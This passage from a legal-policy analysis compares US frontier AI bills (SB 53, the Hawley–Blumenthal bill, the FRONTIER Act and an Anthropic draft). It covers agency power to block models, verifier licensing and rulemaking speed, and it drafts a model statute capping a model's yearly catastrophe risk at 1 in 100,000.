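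Both bills restrict how agencies can update which models are covered. Each initially covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it, which could take nearly as long as passing a new statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce may raise the computing threshold by rule but may not lower it, even though more efficient training could put dangerous models below the threshold. A drafter could fix this by adding "or decrease" to the provision. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an early version of California's vetoed SB 1047 guarded against the same problem by also covering models with similar capabilities.

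### The power to stop a model

The texts differ most in what it takes to keep a model off the market:

| Text | Who can stop a model | Harm required | How much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody under this law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The statute bars deployment until the developer joins testing | None | Not stated |
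| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, by emergency order | As in SB 53, with small changes | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Similar to SB 53 | "Foreseeable and imminent" |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day but no standard that a model must meet. A developer that handed over its code and took part in testing could apparently release a model that did badly on every test. The sponsors mostly wanted information. The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licenses, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A major questions challenge to the testing duty itself would be weak because Congress would have imposed it expressly, but the department could not use the bill to adopt the example rule.

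Commerce could not easily use the FRONTIER Act for that either. The bill's general standard of acceptable mitigation applies to developers' safety frameworks and the organizations that check them, but the power to suspend a model depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a kind of risk, this could mean that the risk must already exist, even if the disaster is decades away. It could also mean that the disaster must be close. The first reading might cover a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing mass death, but the second almost certainly would not. Congress should specify which reading it intends rather than leave the question to a judge.

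Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Commerce would have to present its evidence to a judge of the federal trial court in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend a model. This would prevent a repeat of the June shutdown and give the developer a hearing first, which largely answers any due process claim. But Commerce would lose the deference that judges normally give to an agency's predictions, because the judge would decide whether to block the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, which covers the state laws the bill would override.

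### Amodei's outline

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive made a stronger proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarizes four measures. Developers would assess risk whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, not just at release. The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both release and internal training. A developer would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next. Finally, capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of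 models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The outline mostly gives an agency the power to block models. Its last principle begins to set a standard, but it compares a model's safety with its capability and sets no limit on the remaining risk. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but a statute would need to be more exact. To avoid the problem the Fifth Circuit found in the horse-racing law, a statute should also have private testers report to Commerce and let only Commerce block a model.

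David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a generally chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks's objection has some force, because a leading company knows how to satisfy rules it helped design and can more easily afford to comply. But the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a waiting period would set the leader back the most. The risk of capture probably depends more on who writes the detailed tests than on whether the agency may block a model. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring public comment on the tests and barring the agency from delegating them to an industry group.

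### Reviewing developers' frameworks

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would set minimum requirements and license independent verification organizations rather than approve each developer's framework itself. These organizations would report on the largest developers at least every six months. Before licensing one, Commerce would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable levels of mitigation. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

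This arrangement should survive a private nondelegation challenge because a verifier can criticize a developer but cannot stop a model. Its weakness is that each verifier would judge for itself whether benefits outweighed risks, so two companies could end up with very different risk tolerances. Commerce could prevent this by publishing one method for all verifiers. The section on verifiers penalizes failures such as denying access or not filing reports, but not inadequate safeguards alone.

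Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only have to register and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Licensing makes that less likely, but it has its own drawbacks. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits in the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

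### Fast procedure and its dangers

Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. They point out that governments usually act after a disaster, as when Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think waiting for an AI disaster may leave nobody able to respond.

The FRONTIER Act's schedule supports their concern. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write its rules through full notice and comment. The largest developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier with room for clients. Even if Commerce met its deadline and issued that license the same day, the duty to hire a verifier might not take effect until about 18 months after enactment.

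Exempting the agency from these procedures would save time but make its risk limit much less trustworthy. Commerce would learn from public comments if its test was flawed or if ten respected researchers disagreed with its estimate. The record this process produces also persuades judges to defer. The June controls on Anthropic's models, which Commerce imposed under such an exemption, illustrate the danger of skipping these procedures.

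A better compromise is to let the agency act first and justify itself soon afterward. The FRONTIER Act allows a provisional emergency order, followed by a final one with written findings. Congress could likewise let Commerce issue a temporary risk limit immediately, which would expire after, say, 180 days unless Commerce had taken comments and adopted a permanent one.

If models need approval before release, the statute must also say what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI had not finished testing it in time. Under that rule, models could be released without full testing whenever CAISI had too few staff. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, officials could ban a model by doing nothing. That rule would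 also be harder to defend under the First Amendment, because courts expect prompt decisions from anyone who licenses speech. A fixed deadline with one short extension, plus enough money for testers, is probably the best Congress can do.

The statute would also need to set a deadline for challenging rules in court. Congress often sends challenges to major rules straight to the D.C. Circuit and requires companies to file within 60 days. Doing the same here would stop a company founded in 2035 from challenging a 2027 rule and keep developers from shopping for a favorable judge, but it would also protect a bad rule once the 60 days had passed.

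### A clause for the example rule

A short statute that put the example rule on firm ground might read:

> (a) No person may release a frontier model if the Secretary of Commerce finds that its yearly probability of causing a catastrophe exceeds the limit in subsection (b). (b) The limit is 1 in 100,000. The Secretary shall review it every two years and may by rule set a different limit, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, after considering the lives at risk, the combined risk from all frontier models, the quality of the evidence, and the benefits the public would lose. (c) "Catastrophe" means an event or connected series of events that kills at least 1,000,000 people in the United States and to which the model materially contributes. "Frontier model" means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, as the Secretary defines by rule. (d) A developer shall submit its test results at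 least 60 days before release. The Secretary shall decide in writing within that time, using a method adopted by rule before the evaluation began. The Secretary need not separately find that the risk is significant. (e) The rulemaking and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act apply. A developer may challenge a rule or finding in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. (f) If a court holds any part of this section invalid, the rest remains in force.

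The clause easily satisfies the major questions doctrine because it names the product, the harm and the power to forbid a release. Like the tariff laws that Roberts contrasted with IEEPA, it is explicit and sets limits. Commerce could still lose in court if it stretched the clause's terms, for instance by defining ordinary office software as a frontier model.

The end of Chevron deference would matter little, since 1 in 100,000 needs no interpretation and Congress has expressly told the Secretary to define "frontier model". A court would decide what counts as a "release", including whether giving a model to a few trusted partners is one. It would probably hold that purely internal use is not a release, so Congress would have to add internal use to the statute if it wanted to cover accidents inside a developer's data center.

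The present Court would almost certainly uphold the clause against a nondelegation challenge, because it contains a numerical maximum and minimum, which the FCC's statute did not. Gorsuch might accept the original limit but object to the power to move it within a hundredfold range, which for a model at the limit means between one and 100 expected deaths a year. Thomas would very likely object to that power too. If they prevailed, subsection (f) would leave the original figure in place, and only Congress could change it.

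The clause gives the Secretary the most freedom in choosing the method of estimation. One respectable method might estimate a model's risk at 1 in 90,000 and another at 1 in 300,000. Under subsection (d), the model would be illegal or legal depending on which method Commerce had adopted first. A court would uphold either choice if Commerce had explained it well.
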